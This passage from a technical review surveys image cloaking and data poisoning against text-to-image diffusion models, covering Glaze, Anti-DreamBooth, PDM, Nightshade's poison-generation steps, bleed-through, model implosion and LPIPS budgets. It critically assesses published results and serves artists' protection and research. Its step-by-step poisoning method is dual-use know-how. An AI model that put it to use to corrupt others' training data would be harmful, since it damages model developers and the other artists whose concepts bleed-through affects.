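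$$w \cdot \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\, \| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z'_t, t, c) \|_2^2 \; - \; \|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x+\delta)\|_2$$

where $y$ is a target image and $w$ sets the weight of the denoiser term. They cloaked paintings by van Gogh with a budget of 17/255 and measured how many generated images matched the originals:

| Objective | Matches, textual inversion | Matches, DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
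| No cloak | 90% | 88% |
| Encoder only | 4% | 26% |
| Denoiser only | 2% | 38% |
| Both, $w = 10^3$ | 2% | 4% |
| Both, $w = 10^4$ (default) | 22% | 10% |

The denoiser objective was slightly better than the encoder objective against textual inversion and clearly worse against DreamBooth. Liang and Wu explain that DreamBooth trains the denoiser but leaves the encoder unchanged, so a shift in the latent remains after training. With the default weight, the combination of the two objectives, called "fused mode" in the program, did worse against textual inversion than either objective alone, and results did not change steadily with $w$. These results come from tests on one painter's work, in a manuscript that Liang and Wu marked as unfinished.

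The target image also mattered. When the encoder objective was used against DreamBooth, a black image as the target raised the FID from 274 to 326, while a high-contrast photograph of a building raised it to 498. The comparison covered only four targets, but if this holds more widely, plain targets like PhotoGuard's are a poor choice against fine-tuning.

### Anti-DreamBooth: a surrogate that changes during the search

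Fine-tuning creates a circular problem for any attack on the denoiser. The owner wants a high error in the model that the mimic ends up with, but that model will have trained on the perturbed pictures precisely in order to lower its error on them. Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, state this as one optimisation inside another:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathcal{L}(\theta^*, x) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DreamBooth}}(\theta, x+\delta)$$

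In the inner problem, the mimic trains a model on the perturbed photographs. The outer problem is to find a perturbation that makes the trained model predict badly on the clean photographs. Solving this exactly would require a complete fine-tuning run for every small change to $\delta$, so Van Le and colleagues tried two approximations.

The simpler one fine-tunes a surrogate model on a few clean photographs of the person and keeps it fixed while the program searches for the perturbation. But this surrogate has never trained on a perturbed picture, as the mimic's model will. The second approximation alternates between training and searching. In each round, the program:

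1. copies the surrogate and fine-tunes the copy on clean photographs of the person;
2. uses the copy to update the perturbation, so as to raise the prediction error on the perturbed photographs;
3. trains the surrogate itself on the newly perturbed photographs.

After several rounds, the surrogate resembles a model that somebody has fine-tuned on cloaked pictures, and the perturbation has to keep working against it.

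The team protected four photographs of each of 50 people from the VGGFace2 dataset and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them. A face detector found no face in 7% of the images generated after training on unprotected photographs, compared with 56% with the fixed surrogate and 63% with the alternating one. In a study with 40 participants, the average number of good-quality images in a set of six fell from 4.72 to 0.42, and the number showing the right person fell from 3.70 to 1.16.

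Van Le and colleagues conclude that alternating works better, but their evidence is mixed. On a second dataset, CelebA-HQ, the fixed surrogate did slightly better (34% against 31%) and took two minutes on a data-centre GPU, compared with five for alternating. The protection was also fairly visible, with an average LPIPS of 0.21 on VGGFace2, nominally about four times Glaze's budget.

They also tried giving all the photographs a common target so that the perturbations would not cancel out. On VGGFace2, the face detector then failed in 7% of images, the same rate as without protection. This is surprising because a common target is central to Glaze.

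### What goes wrong during fine-tuning

A model fine-tuned on cloaked pictures often produces distorted, noisy images, even though the pictures themselves look almost normal. In *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) attribute this to shortcut learning, in which a model learns an easy pattern in its training data instead of the one its user intended.

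During DreamBooth training, the model learns a meaning for the rare string [V] in the captions, which could be the person's face or the perturbation in all of the photographs. Liu and colleagues argue that the perturbation is easier to learn, because its fine, high-frequency patterns are simpler than a face. DreamBooth's procedure probably helps, since the extra pictures it uses to preserve the meaning of "person" are clean, so the perturbation appears only with [V]. When the mimic later asks for a photo of [V], the model generates a strong version of the noise.

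Two observations support this account. Random noise of the same strength doesn't harm fine-tuning, so the damage depends on the computed pattern. The generated portraits are also more distorted than the pictures the model trained on, so the model has not just copied a faint texture. Liu and colleagues then used CLIP to compare the photographs with phrases, and found that the perturbation moved the photographs away from descriptions of a person and towards descriptions of noise.

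The CLIP result is weaker evidence than it seems. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, but fine-tuning doesn't use CLIP's image encoder, so a mismatch there cannot itself cause the failure. The result shows only that the perturbation also misleads a related network.

Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by giving the noise its own phrase. They added "with t@j noisy pattern" to the captions of the cloaked photographs and "without t@j noisy pattern" to those of the clean ones, then used the second phrase again when generating images. If [V] had absorbed the noise because no other word was available, the new phrase should let [V] refer to the person instead. Combined with image restoration, this produced better portraits than fine-tuning on the unprotected photographs, and removing the phrases worsened the results more than removing any other component. But replacing the first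 phrase with "bhi noisy perturbation" lowered the average score from 0.34 to −0.61, a sensitivity to wording that a general account of shortcut learning does not predict.

Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, build on a different explanation from earlier work. It concerns the *residual*, the denoiser's prediction minus the true noise:

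$$r = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon$$

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce this residual on the cloaked pictures. According to this explanation, the model learns to correct for the errors that the cloaks cause, and it keeps applying that correction when it generates new images, which have no cloak. The corrections add up to one consistent fault if all the cloaks push the residual in the same direction, but mostly do not if each cloak pushes it in a different direction.

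Park and colleagues tested this by comparing objectives under otherwise equal conditions. Their identity score combines how often a generated image contains a detectable face with how closely the face resembles the person, and lower values mean better protection. Without a cloak, the average size of the residual was 40.5 and the identity score was 0.406. AdvDM's objective raised the average size the most, to 57.4, but lowered the score only to 0.346. An objective that pushed every residual $r_p$ along the residual $r_t$ of one fixed target image raised the average size to 52.1 and lowered the score to 0.069. These results suggest that a large error gives little protection unless it has the same direction across pictures.

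The same experiments suggest why Anti-DreamBooth's common target failed. A program can pull the residual towards the target by minimising the squared distance between them, which expands to

$$\|r_p - r_t\|_2^2 = \|r_p\|_2^2 - 2\langle r_p, r_t\rangle + \|r_t\|_2^2$$

The first term rewards a smaller residual, which the mimic's training also tries to minimize, while the middle term rewards movement along the target direction. With this objective, the residual shrank to 33.2, below that of an uncloaked picture, and at perturbation budgets up to 8/255 faces were less protected than with no cloak. Park and colleagues keep only the middle term, divided by the length of $r_t$. It is uncertain whether the first term fully explains the older failure, because they did not rerun Anti-DreamBooth's targeted version.

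The two explanations are compatible because the shortcut account concerns which word the model attaches the fault to, while the residual account concerns why some perturbations produce a stronger fault than others.

### Cloaking without a search for each picture

The methods described so far run a new search for every picture, or for every small set of pictures of one person. This is slow for somebody with a large portfolio, so several groups have trained a network once and then used it to produce cloaks without a search.

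One such method, *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (Devulapally, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), changes the latent directly. It encodes a picture, converts the latent into a noisy one, and uses a small network to shift it. A diffusion model then removes the noise in four steps, and the decoder produces the picture that the owner publishes. The developers trained the network to raise a mimic's loss while keeping the published picture within a pixel budget of 10/255. Four steps is a compromise, because a single step damages the picture and a long sequence gradually undoes the shift.

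The network has about 145,000 parameters and takes less than 0.2 seconds per picture. In Devulapally and colleagues' tests, the published pictures had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 42.3 decibels, against at most 32.8 for the older methods, or roughly a ninth of the squared pixel error of the best older method. This ratio is unusually high for pictures that have passed through an encoder and a decoder, because that process loses some detail. The evidence for protection is also hard to interpret. The team cleaned every picture before fine-tuning and gave no result for unprotected pictures, so some of the damage to the imitations may come from the cleaning.

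Park and colleagues describe two other fast methods, both of which produce the cloak in one pass. RID trains a network against several surrogate models at once, and FastProtect chooses from a set of ready-made perturbations according to the picture's latent. Park and colleagues' own generator, PDM (protective diffusion model), is a diffusion model that generates perturbations instead of pictures. It starts with noise and refines it in 50 steps into a cloak for the given picture.

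They trained PDM in two stages. It first learned to imitate cloaks found by searching with the shared-direction objective, using randomly varied step sizes and numbers of steps. Training it directly on that objective then improved it further. When they trained the same network to produce a cloak in a single pass, protection was weaker, especially for artworks. One fixed perturbation for all pictures did far worse. Five refinement steps took 0.16 seconds and still beat all the older methods in the comparison.

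### Speed, strength and visible change compared

Park and colleagues ran the older methods and their own under the same conditions, with a budget of 12/255, on 20 people and 20 artists with four pictures each. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA and measured the time per picture on a consumer graphics card. For both similarity scores, lower values mean better protection:

| Method | What it disturbs | Seconds per picture | LPIPS, faces | Identity score | LPIPS, art | Style similarity |
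|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | – | 0.443 | – | 0.379 |
| PhotoGuard | Encoder | 4.27 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.115 | 0.254 |
| Mist | Encoder and denoiser | 11.25 | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
| AdvDM | Denoiser | 11.10 | 0.219 | 0.345 | 0.137 | 0.359 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Denoiser | 92.36 | 0.221 | 0.311 | 0.144 | 0.324 |
| RID | Trained network | 0.26 | 0.219 | 0.362 | 0.164 | 0.374 |
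| PDM | Denoiser, trained network | 1.04 | 0.244 | 0.061 | 0.164 | 0.156 |
| PDM, weakened | Denoiser, trained network | 1.04 | 0.191 | 0.084 | 0.123 | 0.207 |

On artworks, PDM at full strength is clearly more visible than PhotoGuard, so the weakened version is a fairer comparison. It is about as visible as PhotoGuard and moderately more protective, lowering style similarity to 0.207, compared with 0.254 for PhotoGuard. On faces, it is both less visible and more protective. RID barely protects artworks, but its developers trained the released version only on faces. MetaCloak, the slowest method in the test, needed almost 28 minutes per picture and protected less than PhotoGuard.

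The developers of the winning method produced these rankings using automatic scores, without human raters. The rankings also conflict with the results of Liu and colleagues, who fine-tuned with DreamBooth on photographs of four people. In that study, the alternating version of Anti-DreamBooth did the most damage of seven protections and PhotoGuard did the least. The two studies used different fine-tuning methods and ran the attacks differently. Either difference could change the order, so neither ranking can be assumed to hold generally.

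A cloak that disturbs the encoder is fast to compute, needed less than 5 GB of memory in Park and colleagues' test, and requires no guess about the mimic's captions. Because DreamBooth, LoRA and textual inversion all leave the encoder unchanged, the shifted latent enters training whichever one the mimic picks. The owner can also choose the target that the latent shifts toward, as in Glaze. However, the cloak depends entirely on the encoder, so a mimic whose base model has a different one may get an almost normal latent.

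Disturbing the denoiser makes more sense when its weights will stay the same, as in textual inversion or the editing of a single photograph, where the cloak can also override the prompt. This approach targets the quantity that training depends on, but fine-tuning can undo much of the effect, and using a changing surrogate to anticipate this takes time and memory. PDM's results suggest that a shared target direction can overcome much of this weakness. An encoder cloak is the simpler choice for a painter who knows nothing about the mimic's method, and the evidence from LoRA makes a denoiser cloak without a shared target hard to justify.

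## Poisoning a base model: how Nightshade works and what it does to the output

A mimic fine-tunes a model on a few dozen images, most of which may be cloaked. A company training a base model collects hundreds of millions, so one artist's pictures are a tiny share of the data. According to the Nightshade paper, earlier poisoning attacks typically needed poison approaching 20% of the training set. For a dataset of 600 million images, that would be close to 120 million poison images. Nightshade needs far fewer because it tries to corrupt one concept at a time, and most concepts have little training data.

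### Concept sparsity

Shan and colleagues measured how often concepts appear in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of 600 million image-caption pairs that developers often use to train open generators. They treated each noun as a concept. Over 92% of the concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions, or fewer than 240,000. The researchers call this *concept sparsity*.

A model also learns about dogs from pictures captioned "puppy", so counting only captions with the word "dog" understates how much it learns about the concept. The team therefore also counted captions with related words, which they identified by the distance between the words' vectors in CLIP's text encoder. Even by this broader count, over 92% of the concepts were each linked to less than 0.2% of the dataset, or 1.2 million pairs.

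Someone who wants to change what a generator produces for "dog" therefore has to outweigh only the training images of dogs and similar animals. There are still many of these when a model is trained from scratch, but far fewer in continued training. If an update contains 100,000 images and a concept appears in 0.04% of the captions, only about 40 of the new images show it.

### The plain mislabelling attack

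The simplest way to exploit concept sparsity is the dirty-label attack, which pairs images with the wrong captions, for example pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Each pair trains the denoiser to associate the word "dog" with the latent of a cat. Shan and colleagues showed that poisoning a large generator was feasible, needing only 500 to 1,000 of these pairs in their tests.

Publishing other people's pictures under false captions is easy to spot and of little use to an artist who wants to protect her own work. Nightshade hides the mismatch between picture and caption in the pixels and needs fewer images.

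### How Nightshade makes a poison image

The Markup's *Meet Nightshade, a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023) illustrates Nightshade's aim with the prompt "photo of a dog", for which a poisoned generator produces a cat. The article also mentions mislabelled metadata, but Nightshade's poison images have accurate captions. The attacker starts with captioned dog pictures and an open generator, then follows three steps.

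Nightshade uses the generator's text encoder to compare each caption with the word "dog". It keeps the 5,000 closest captions and picks the required number from them at random. A caption such as "a photo of a dog on grass" is likely to rank high. The caption "our summer holiday, with the neighbours and their dog" is mostly about other things, so training on it would spread the poison's effect over other words. The random choice makes it harder for a trainer to guess which captions the attacker used.

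The attacker chooses a destination concept, here "cat", and prompts the generator with "a photo of a cat" to produce anchor images. The attacker uses these images only as targets for the perturbation and never publishes them.

**Perturbing the real pictures.** The program pairs each selected dog picture $x$ with an anchor image $x_a$ and searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\, \Phi(x_a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| < p$$

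where $\Phi$ is the encoder of the surrogate model and $p$ is the perturbation budget, which the program measures with LPIPS. The result looks like the original dog and keeps its truthful caption, but its latent lies closer to that of a cat.

Nightshade uses almost the same calculation as Glaze, but its target is a picture of a different subject rather than a restyled copy of the same picture. The attacker uses this target to change the content that the generator associates with a word.

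### Why a few consistent images can outweigh many clean ones

During training, each picture pushes the denoiser's weights in some direction. Clean pictures of dogs vary in breed, pose, background, lighting and medium, and some web captions are wrong, so the pushes only partly agree. Suppose each push has a component of size $a$ in a direction common to all the pictures and one of size $b$ in a random direction. After $N$ pictures, the common components add up to $aN$, while the random ones largely cancel and their sum grows only like $b\sqrt{N}$.

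Nightshade is designed to make $a$ large. The captions all focus on the same word, and the anchors all come from one generator given one prompt, which tends to produce typical cats in plain view. Poison images also conflict with what an existing model has learned, so they produce a high loss and a large gradient. Another clean dog image produces only a small gradient because the model already predicts ordinary dogs fairly well.

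If the common component were 0.1 for a clean picture and 1 for a poison image (invented numbers), 100 poison images would balance 1,000 clean ones. This also explains why Nightshade uses generated anchors instead of real photographs of cats, which would vary almost as much as the dog pictures do.

### Tests on four generators

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on four models. They trained one latent diffusion model from scratch on a million captioned images from the Conceptual Captions dataset. The other three were the existing generators Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd, which they trained further, each on 100,000 clean images plus the poison. They attacked 121 concepts, of which 91 were common objects and 30 were art styles.

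The team used CLIP to classify the object or style in each generated image and check whether the attack had changed it. They also asked 185 people to rate how accurately the prompt described the image, and counted an attack as successful if the raters found the description inaccurate.

Effects appeared with 50 poison images for a concept, and with 200 the success rate was over 84%. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that Nightshade needs about 100, a tenth to a fifth of the number the mislabelling attack required.

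The number of poison images needed depends heavily on how much clean data they compete with. In continued training on 100,000 images, a concept that appears in 0.04% of the captions has about 40 clean images, so 200 poison images outnumber them five to one. Some concepts, such as common animals, must appear more often than that, and the model already knows all the concepts from its earlier training. Even so, 200 poison images, about 0.2% of the new training data, may be a large share of the new data for the concept they target.

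Shan and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data and found that an attack needed poison images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. A concept with 10,000 related images would need about 200 poison images, and one with a million would need about 20,000 if the ratio held at that scale. The ratio is therefore more useful than the headline count for judging whether an attack is feasible. An attack on a commercial model would also require enough poison images to reach the trainer and get through its filters and recaptioning.

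The effect also persisted when the team trained a poisoned model on 200,000 more clean images. If those images were an ordinary sample, a concept found in 0.04% of images would have appeared in only about 80 of them. The result suggests that routine updates do not quickly remove the poison. A trainer who knew which concept was corrupt could collect thousands of clean pictures of it, which would be a much harder test of whether the effect lasts.

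### Bleed-through to related concepts

Someone who gets cats for "dog" might try "puppy" or "husky" instead. This often fails too, because the damage spreads to concepts with similar meanings, an effect that Shan and colleagues call *bleed-through*. They measured it by grouping 2,000 concepts according to the distance between their text vectors and that of the poisoned concept:

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Success, 100 poison images | Success, 200 poison images | Success, 300 poison images |
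|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

With 200 poison images, the attack corrupted the five concepts closest to the target almost as much as the target itself. More than 96% of the concepts were at a distance of more than 9 from the target and hardly changed. Adding more poison images had little effect on the success rate for the target, which was already near its ceiling, but raised the rate for concepts at distances between 6 and 9 from 22% to 55%.

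Bleed-through can extend from a style to related artists and objects. Poisoning "fantasy art" also made SDXL produce incorrect images for prompts for a dragon and for the work of the fantasy illustrator Michael Whelan, although neither appeared in the poison captions.

Martin and colleagues attribute the spread to structure that related concepts share in the embedding space. Cross-attention makes this concrete. The denoiser multiplies a word's vector $c$ by matrices of learned weights before it uses the word to alter the image. Suppose that poisoning changes one of these matrices by $\Delta W$. The effect on the poisoned word is $\Delta W c$, and on another word with vector $c'$ it is $\Delta W c'$. The two effects can differ by no more than

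$$\|\Delta W c - \Delta W c'\| \le \|\Delta W\| \, \|c - c'\|$$

so if the vectors are close together, the changes are too. The same property lets a generator draw sensible pictures for rare words, by treating them much like common words with similar meanings.

Bleed-through helps image owners because it makes a corrupted word harder to avoid by rephrasing the prompt. But an artist who poisons a broad term can also damage the model's output for other artists' names or for subjects she did not want to affect.

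### Poisoning many concepts at once

A single attack leaves most of the model intact. When Shan and colleagues poisoned many concepts in the same model, SDXL deteriorated on prompts in general. They measured this with FID, where lower is better, and with a CLIP score for how well images match their prompts, where higher is better:

| Concepts poisoned in SDXL | FID | CLIP alignment |
|---|---|---|
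| 0 | 15.0 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 28.5 | 0.27 |
| 250 | 39.6 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 47.4 | 0.21 |

With 250 poisoned concepts, SDXL did worse on both measures than AttnGAN, a much older generator from 2017, which scored 35.5 and 0.26.

Ding and colleagues, from the same University of Chicago group, call this *model implosion* and tried to explain it. They first looked at cross-attention maps, which show the regions of a generated image that the denoiser associates with a given word. For a small attack, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 20,000 images, 200 of them poisoned. When the poison linked "bird" to chandeliers, the prompt "a photo of bird" produced a chandelier, and the map for "bird" highlighted the chandelier's shape. When the poison linked "fish" to bicycles instead, the model still produced normal birds, and the map for "bird" was also normal.

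They then poisoned between 100 and 500 concepts, with 40 poison images for each, in a fine-tuning set of 50,000. As the number of poisoned concepts rose, pictures of a seashell and pictures of a balloon gradually became incoherent, although neither concept had any poison images. The maps for these concepts turned into scattered noise. In prompts with two objects, such as a dog wearing a hat, the maps for both words became noisy and nearly identical, so the denoiser no longer matched each word to its own part of the image.

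### Ding and colleagues' explanation

Cross-attention is too complicated to analyse directly, so Ding and colleagues replaced it with a simpler matching problem. One graph contains the text vectors, with links that show how similar they are, and a second graph does the same for the image vectors. Training has to match each text vector with an image vector, using the captioned images as examples. Ding and colleagues then defined a measure of how hard the examples are to learn, *Alignment Difficulty* (AD):

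$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i} D(x_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{1-\beta}{N^2}\sum_{i,k} \big| D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k) - D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k) \big|$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the vectors of the $i$th image and its caption, $N$ is the number of pairs, and each $D$ is a distance scaled between 0 and 1. The first term is the average mismatch between an image and its caption. The second measures whether similar images have similar captions. Ding and colleagues set the weight $\beta$ to 0.8 and computed all the distances with CLIP.

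Poisoning one concept barely changes AD. If 40 of 50,000 pairs are poisoned, the first term can add at most about $0.8 \times 0.0008 = 0.00064$, and the second adds even less. Ding and colleagues conjecture that the model therefore learns the false association as easily as a true one, and that its other associations do not change.

When many concepts are poisoned, the training examples conflict. "Apple" is paired with pictures of apples and hats, "hat" with pictures of hats and perhaps lamps, and similar words add more contradictions. Ding and colleagues conjecture that a real model lacks the capacity to learn all these combinations, so it learns weighted averages instead. The average of the latents of an apple, a hat and a lamp may not correspond to any recognisable picture, and the decoder turns it into an incoherent image.

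This account is only partly proven. The theorem shows that, if clean concepts are well separated, some arrangement of the poison makes AD grow with the number of poisoned concepts. It does not show that a high AD makes a generator collapse, and the analysis cannot predict the AD at which a particular model will fail.

### How well the experiments support it

To test the account, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and generated five images for each of 1,000 common concepts, half of them from the pool in which they chose the poisoned ones. Their main score, *model utility*, is the share of images that both match the prompt and look good, according to CLIP-based thresholds. The perturbed poison came from Nightshade's released code:

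| Concepts poisoned | Share of poison in the data | AD, mislabelled | Utility, mislabelled | AD, perturbed | Utility, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 88.4% | 0.441 | 88.4% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 57.6% | 0.446 | 66.3% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 41.6% | 0.453 | 55.2% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 35.6% | 0.465 | 47.3% |

Utility falls as AD rises within each kind of attack, but the relationship is weaker across the two kinds. Perturbed poison for 500 concepts has a slightly lower AD than mislabelled poison for 100 (0.465 against 0.470), yet it reduces utility further (to 47.3% against 57.6%). This is probably because Ding and colleagues computed AD with CLIP, while Nightshade's perturbations target the generator's encoder. CLIP still encodes a perturbed image of a dog much like a normal one, so AD understates the mismatch the generator trains on.

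Poison also makes up a large share of the training data. Ding and colleagues describe 40 images per concept as a very weak attack. That is true for any one concept, but at 250 concepts a fifth of the training data is poison, the same 20% that older attacks needed. They say the earlier Nightshade work also assumed 40 images per concept in a set of 50,000. Causing the collapse therefore takes many more poisoned images than attacking one concept, and a commercial update with millions of images would need far more still to reach the same share.

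Each new concept brought another 40 poison images, so these runs do not separate the effect of adding concepts from the effect of adding poison. For mislabelled images, the average mismatch between picture and caption rose by almost exactly the same amount for every concept added, while the second term of AD fell slightly, so AD mostly measured how much poison the data contained. A clearer test would spread the same 20,000 poison images over 50, 250 and 500 concepts.

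Bleed-through is a simpler explanation that needs no limit on capacity. In Shan and colleagues' measurements of 2,000 concepts, each had on average 18 others within a distance of 6. If somebody poisons 250 of the concepts at random, there is about a 10% chance that none of a given concept's 18 neighbours is poisoned. Most concepts would therefore be affected by at least one nearby attack, and several attacks could pull the same word towards different destinations. Ding and colleagues count concepts as unrelated beyond a distance of 4.8, but bleed-through was still considerable at distances up to 9, so it could have reached the seashell and the balloon.

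However, the poisoned concepts were not the worst affected, as they would be if bleed-through were the only cause. After training on perturbed poison for 100 concepts, 81% of the images for poisoned concepts matched their prompts, compared with 72% for unpoisoned concepts and 90% for the unpoisoned model. With mislabelled poison, the two groups of concepts did about equally badly. Forty images apparently did little to make the model produce a cat when asked for a dog, but the poisoned data as a whole damaged the model. This fits a general failure of alignment better than many separate attacks spreading to neighbouring concepts.

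Some of the damage may come from the training settings rather than the poison. Ding and colleagues specify a learning rate for the poisoned models in particular. If the unpoisoned model was trained at a different rate, that difference could account for part of the drop between zero and 100 poisoned concepts. It would not explain the further decline between 100 and 500, provided that all the poisoned models used the same rate.

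### Differences between models

The other generators deteriorated too, but not in the same way. With mislabelled poison for 100 concepts, utility fell from 87.7% to 49.5% on SDXL and from 89.1% to 18.1% on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Many of the images from version 2.1 were blocks of a single colour, yet CLIP classified 85% of that model's images as matching their prompts. Only the aesthetic score revealed the failure, as just 29% of the images scored above its threshold.

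Ding and colleagues suspect that the decoders of these two models handle unusual latents badly because developers trained them on higher-quality images. If so, some of the collapse occurs after the denoiser finishes, and the same poison could do less harm to a model whose decoder handles such latents better. They did not swap decoders to test this.

A model trained from scratch on 150,000 pairs also lost quality. Its utility fell from 72.8% to 52.2% with 100 concepts poisoned, 46.8% with 250 and 47.8% with 500. Choosing less common words made little difference on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With 500 concepts poisoned, utility on a separate set of clean concepts was 37.5% when the poisoned words were among the 500 most frequent, and 39.2% when they ranked between 1,501 and 2,000.

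The existing generators in both studies date from 2022 and 2023, so the thresholds of 200 images and 250 concepts apply to those models and training sets. A trainer would also find a collapse hard to overlook. Ding and colleagues found that standard defences against poisoning neither prevented the collapse nor repaired the model efficiently, and that the practical remedy was to restore a version saved before the attack. The trainer then loses what it spent on the update but keeps the older model, including everything that model had learned from artists' work. A single corrupted concept causes less damage, but a developer who checks only average quality could miss it and release the model.

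## Deciding how visible the change may be

The owner of a picture has to choose a perturbation budget, which most tools express as a cap on either the change to each pixel value or the LPIPS distance from the original picture. Neither number corresponds directly to what a viewer notices.

### A cap on each pixel value

A cap of 8/255 lets the program raise or lower each colour value by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. PhotoGuard and AdvDM use caps of this kind, which are easy to enforce and prevent a large change to any single value but do not restrict how the changes are arranged.

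In a photograph of a clear sky above a wood, raising every pixel value by 8 makes the picture slightly brighter, which few people would notice without the original beside it. Raising some pixels by 8 and lowering their neighbours by 8 keeps the overall brightness the same but gives the sky a visible grain. In the wood, where neighbouring pixels may already differ by dozens of levels, the leaves hide the same grain. Both versions reach the cap everywhere and have a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30.1 decibels, because neither measure accounts for how the changes are arranged.

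Blur is a well-known example of the opposite problem, because it changes the pixel values little but the appearance a lot (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*).

LPIPS can vary widely between pictures cloaked with the same method and pixel cap. When Kang and colleagues chose a cap that gave their cloaked artworks an average LPIPS of 0.15, a tenth of the artworks had an LPIPS of about 0.28 or more, and the highest was 0.47.

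### How LPIPS is computed

LPIPS stands for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. Zhang and colleagues built it from networks that other researchers had trained to classify photographs. To compare two images, the program runs both through such a network and records the features at several layers. At each position in a layer, it scales each image's list of features to length one and takes the difference between the two lists. It then multiplies each entry by a weight, squares the results and adds them up. Averaging over the positions and summing over the layers gives

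$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x') = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{i} \big\| w_l \odot (\hat{y}_{l,i} - \hat{y}'_{l,i}) \big\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{y}_{l,i}$ is the scaled list for image $x$ at position $i$ of layer $l$, $N_l$ is the number of positions in that layer, and $w_l$ holds the weights. The features respond to edges and textures that span many pixels, so the arrangement of a change affects the result.

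The weights come from human judgements. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a 64-by-64-pixel image patch with two distorted versions of it and chose the version closer to the original. Each choice took about three seconds. The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts, compression and the output of imperfect neural networks. The team collected about 484,000 judgements and used part of them to fit the weights.

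Two people made the same choice only 73.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The network features matched people's choices in 67% to 69% of cases even before the team fitted any weights, compared with 63.2% for a plain pixel-by-pixel distance. LPIPS is therefore a better guide than pixel differences, but only by a few percentage points.

A second experiment tested more directly what people notice. Participants saw two patches for one second each, with a quarter of a second between them, and said whether the patches were the same. The measures that did well on the first task also tended to do well on this one, with a correlation of 0.93. Both tasks test whether a measure ranks pairs of images correctly, but they don't establish an LPIPS value below which people see no difference.

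### What budgets of 0.05 and 0.07 guarantee

Glaze uses a budget of 0.05, and Nightshade uses 0.07, a value taken from earlier work. Both limits keep a picture close to its original in the network's features, averaged over the picture. This restricts the change, but the change can still be visible in several ways.

LPIPS averages across positions, so a cloak that contributes 0.05 at every position has the same score as one that contributes 0.5 over a tenth of the picture and nothing elsewhere. If that tenth is the face in a portrait, a viewer may notice the second cloak immediately. An LPIPS budget also doesn't limit how much any single pixel can change. The people who supplied the judgements behind LPIPS looked at small patches, so a faint pattern that repeats across a whole canvas could be more noticeable than the score suggests.

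The search adds another risk. The program looks for changes that shift the latent a lot while raising LPIPS little, so it will tend to favour changes whose visibility LPIPS underestimates. The distortions in the human experiments did not include perturbations computed this way.

*CLPIPS* (2026), a paper on adapting the measure to individual users, also objects that LPIPS gives one score for overall similarity, whereas one person may care most about colour and another about composition or style. A cartoonist may reject a roughened outline that a landscape painter would accept at the same score. Scores also depend on which network computes them, so values from different studies are only roughly comparable.

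### What artists would post

The best evidence on acceptable visibility comes from the first Glaze survey. Shan and colleagues showed each of 1,156 artists three randomly chosen pairs of original and cloaked pictures, and asked whether they would post the cloaked version on their own website instead of the original. At a budget of 0.05, over 92% were willing or very willing. Lowering the budget to 0.03 raised this only slightly, to 94.3%. At 0.2, where the team describes the change as clearly visible, 32.8% were still willing.

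Many of these artists already lowered the quality of their pictures slightly to protect them. More than 80% said they added watermarks or posted at reduced resolution. One wrote, "I am willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection."

Raising the cloak strength from 0.05 to 0.2 increased artist-rated protection success by less than three percentage points, while the share of artists willing to post fell by about 60 percentage points. These figures give little reason to go above 0.05, but success was already close to its maximum at that level, so the survey could not have shown a large benefit from a stronger cloak. Hönig and colleagues later measured much weaker protection with a different fine-tuning script, and extra strength might matter more under those conditions.

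The survey measured whether artists were willing to post the pictures, not whether they could see a change. An artist can see the grain, dislike it and still post the picture because the alternative seems worse. The Glaze paper's summary goes further than the survey question, stating that 92% found the perturbations small enough not to disrupt the value of their art. The artists also saw the original beside the copy, which makes a change easier to spot than it would be for a visitor to a website. But they were mostly judging other people's pictures and might be stricter about their own.

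### Where the change shows

Ahn and colleagues (2024) explain in *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models* that people notice noise much more in smooth areas than in textured ones. Flat colour and smooth gradients are therefore the hardest places to hide a cloak. Line art has the same problem because most of it is blank paper, where any speckle stands out. Skin does too, because painters and photographers often render it with very gradual changes of tone.

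The comparison by Park and colleagues fits this. At the same pixel cap, the average LPIPS of PhotoGuard's perturbation was about twice as high on photographs of faces as on artworks. Smooth skin is probably only part of the reason, since portraits often have smooth backgrounds too.

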